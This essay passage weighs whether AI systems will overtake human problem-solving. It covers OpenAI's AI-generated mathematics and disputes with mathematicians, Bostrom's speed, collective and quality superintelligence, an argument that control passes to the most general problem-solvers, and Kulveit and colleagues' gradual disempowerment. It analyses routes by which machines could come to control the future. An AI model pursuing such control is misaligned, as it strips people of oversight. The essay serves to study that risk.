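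Poor writing accounts for some of this, and better writing might fix that part. OpenAI has promised to present future papers better and to pay for workshops on the major results. It is too early to say that any of these proofs is beyond human understanding, because mathematicians usually need months or years to absorb a major proof by a person, and they received hundreds at once.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from the advisory group AGMAI, distinguishes papers that some mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody understands yet. The group thinks ordinary publication suits the first kind. For the others, it wants mathematicians to lead the work of understanding them and laboratories to fund it.

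### Producing, checking, understanding and choosing

People can lose one role in problem-solving and keep another, and the size of the gap between people and machines affects each role differently.

Producing the best solution is the easiest role for people to lose, since a machine only has to be reliably better. For some years after Deep Blue, people could still improve on a chess program's play. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. As the programs improved, human help became less useful, and today a player who overrules a leading chess program usually chooses a worse move. Working with a machine may therefore improve the solution only while the machine's lead is small.

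People keep solving problems in fields where others value human effort for its own sake. For example, one database contains 31,559 Go games that 1,852 people played in the years after AlphaGo. This gives engineers and doctors little reassurance, since few customers would choose a weaker bridge just because a person designed it.

People can more easily keep checking the work of increasingly capable machines when they have a quick and reliable procedure. A valid Lean proof is equally trustworthy whether the system that wrote it is slightly or vastly more capable than a mathematician. The computer checks the proof, and a person has to make sure that it proves the right statement, which is usually a few lines long even if the proof runs to a thousand pages. No such procedure exists for a plan to reform a country's pensions, so a person who cannot follow the reasoning has to trust the plan or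 wait decades to see what happens.

How much people understand seems to depend on how far the machine is ahead of them and how much effort goes into teaching them. The grandmasters learned concepts that researchers had carefully selected for them, and Go players practiced with a program for years, but mathematicians got raw manuscripts. Deutsch argues that nothing is beyond human understanding, but he sets no limit on how long understanding might take, so his argument doesn't help someone who has to decide next week.

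The evidence on choosing problems is the weakest. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification, though he expects that to change soon. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems it solved, because the questions were too specialized for OpenAI's staff or went against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae.

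People can be good at choosing problems without having the right to choose them. The advisory group asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish but continued the tests. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In this case mathematicians lost some influence over their subject to OpenAI, and the model's abilities mattered because OpenAI controlled them.

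This evidence from mathematics is all recent. Timothy Gowers, a member of the advisory group, says AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher within one year (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*). At that pace, the roles people still have in late 2026 may not last.

### Three ways to be far beyond human

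In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond the human level could take:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything that a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

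The Navier–Stokes solution is a small-scale example of the collective form. Toyo Keizai reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. That equals about a century of nonstop work by one agent. The effort shows how quickly a company can assemble such a workforce, though success in a single subject does not make the agents superintelligent.

Defenders of the threshold claim can accept that machines will be faster and more numerous than people, so only the quality form of superintelligence contradicts the claim. Bostrom also thinks that each of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the difference between them might not last.

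Speed and numbers may be enough to determine who controls the future. If a court took a year to decide a case, a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human would have the equivalent of 1,000 years to prepare for the ruling.

### From generality to control of the future

People who worry about being overtaken usually care about more than test scores. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans direct the future because they are the most general problem-solvers.
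2. Machines will become more general than humans.
3. The most general problem-solvers direct the future unless something prevents it.
4. Therefore control will pass to machines unless something prevents it.

Complexity alone could support only the premise that machines will become more general, and only if the degree claim is true and people keep building larger systems.

The historical claim that humans are in charge because they are the most general problem-solvers is convincing when humans are compared with other species. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. But people also cooperated in large groups and inherited their ancestors' knowledge, so individual generality is only part of the explanation. Among people, generality is a poor guide to power. No country chooses its leaders by how many kinds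 of problem they can solve, and scientists regularly work for managers who could not do the scientists' jobs.

A system would not necessarily take control just because it was the most general problem-solver. It could solve any problem people gave it and do nothing else. To direct the future, it would also need goals that it pursues without instructions, and the money, machines or authority to pursue them. Chess programs have none of these, and people still decide the rules of chess and who may enter a tournament. But chess programs are too narrow to be much evidence about a general system that works for months on its own.

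### Work, law and tools

Comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo described in 1817, is one reason to expect people to keep some influence. Suppose a machine can write 100 proofs or inspect 10 farms in an hour, and a person can write one proof or inspect one farm. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to inspect one farm it could write 10 proofs, whereas a person could write only one. Everyone can gain if ten people inspect ten farms while the machine writes 100 proofs, because the people could have written only 10 in that hour.

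The principle shows that people would still have useful work as long as machine time is scarce, but that work might not pay enough to live on. Suppose a machine can inspect ten farms an hour and an hour of machine time costs two dollars. Each inspection then costs 20 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that, so a person who inspects one farm an hour can earn at most 20 cents an hour. Wages therefore depend heavily on the size of the gap between machines and people. Even people with well-paid jobs would not necessarily direct the future.

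Institutions and law offer stronger protection. Companies belong to shareholders who may know nothing about engineering, and in a democracy experts' votes count no more than anyone else's. If the law lets only people own property, vote and hold office, they can keep control of machines more general than themselves. However, people who control experts today can get a second opinion from other experts, and courts and armies are made up of people who can refuse an order. These safeguards weaken if all the available experts are machines of the same kind, or if courts and armies run on them.

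The dispute between mathematicians and OpenAI suggests that a norm may not change behavior when nobody can enforce it. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed the Fields medalists' open letter against using open problems to test models, according to Hindustan Times, but the tests continued. A law with penalties might have had more effect.

Others see machines as instruments that extend human generality, as submarines do. On this view, a more general machine makes its users more general too, and the machine is not another party that could be given control. This fits a search program or a proof checker well. It fits less well when users can't judge the machine's advice and approve whatever it recommends, because they are then only nominally in charge. A chess player who always accepts the program's move is in this position, unlike the amateurs who won in 2005, who directed their computers.

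### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep control even if every law stayed in place and no machine rebelled. They argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many separate decisions that each look sensible.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people today. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its citizens for too long may face strikes, lost revenue or an army that won't obey. If machines do most of the work and generate most of the government's revenue, these pressures weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may also lose to a competitor that doesn't. These changes reinforce each other. For example, firms that no longer depend on human workers can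 use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them.

This is a serious answer to all three defenses. Comparative advantage may leave people with work that gives them little bargaining power. Laws last only as long as someone has the power and motive to uphold them. A user who lets an instrument make more and more decisions may not notice when he or she directs it in name only.

Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance in AI. A collection of narrow systems that did most paid work cheaply could have the same effect, even if there were some household chores that none of them could do. People could therefore lose control of the future while remaining the most general problem-solvers. They could also keep control after machines became more general than them, if they made sure that institutions continued to depend on people.

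*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable because the disruption Kulveit and colleagues describe could itself provoke strikes, bans or economic crises that slow AI development. But a slowdown would not by itself reverse the displacement that had already happened. If companies and governments had already stopped relying on people, the systems in use could continue to displace them without getting any better.
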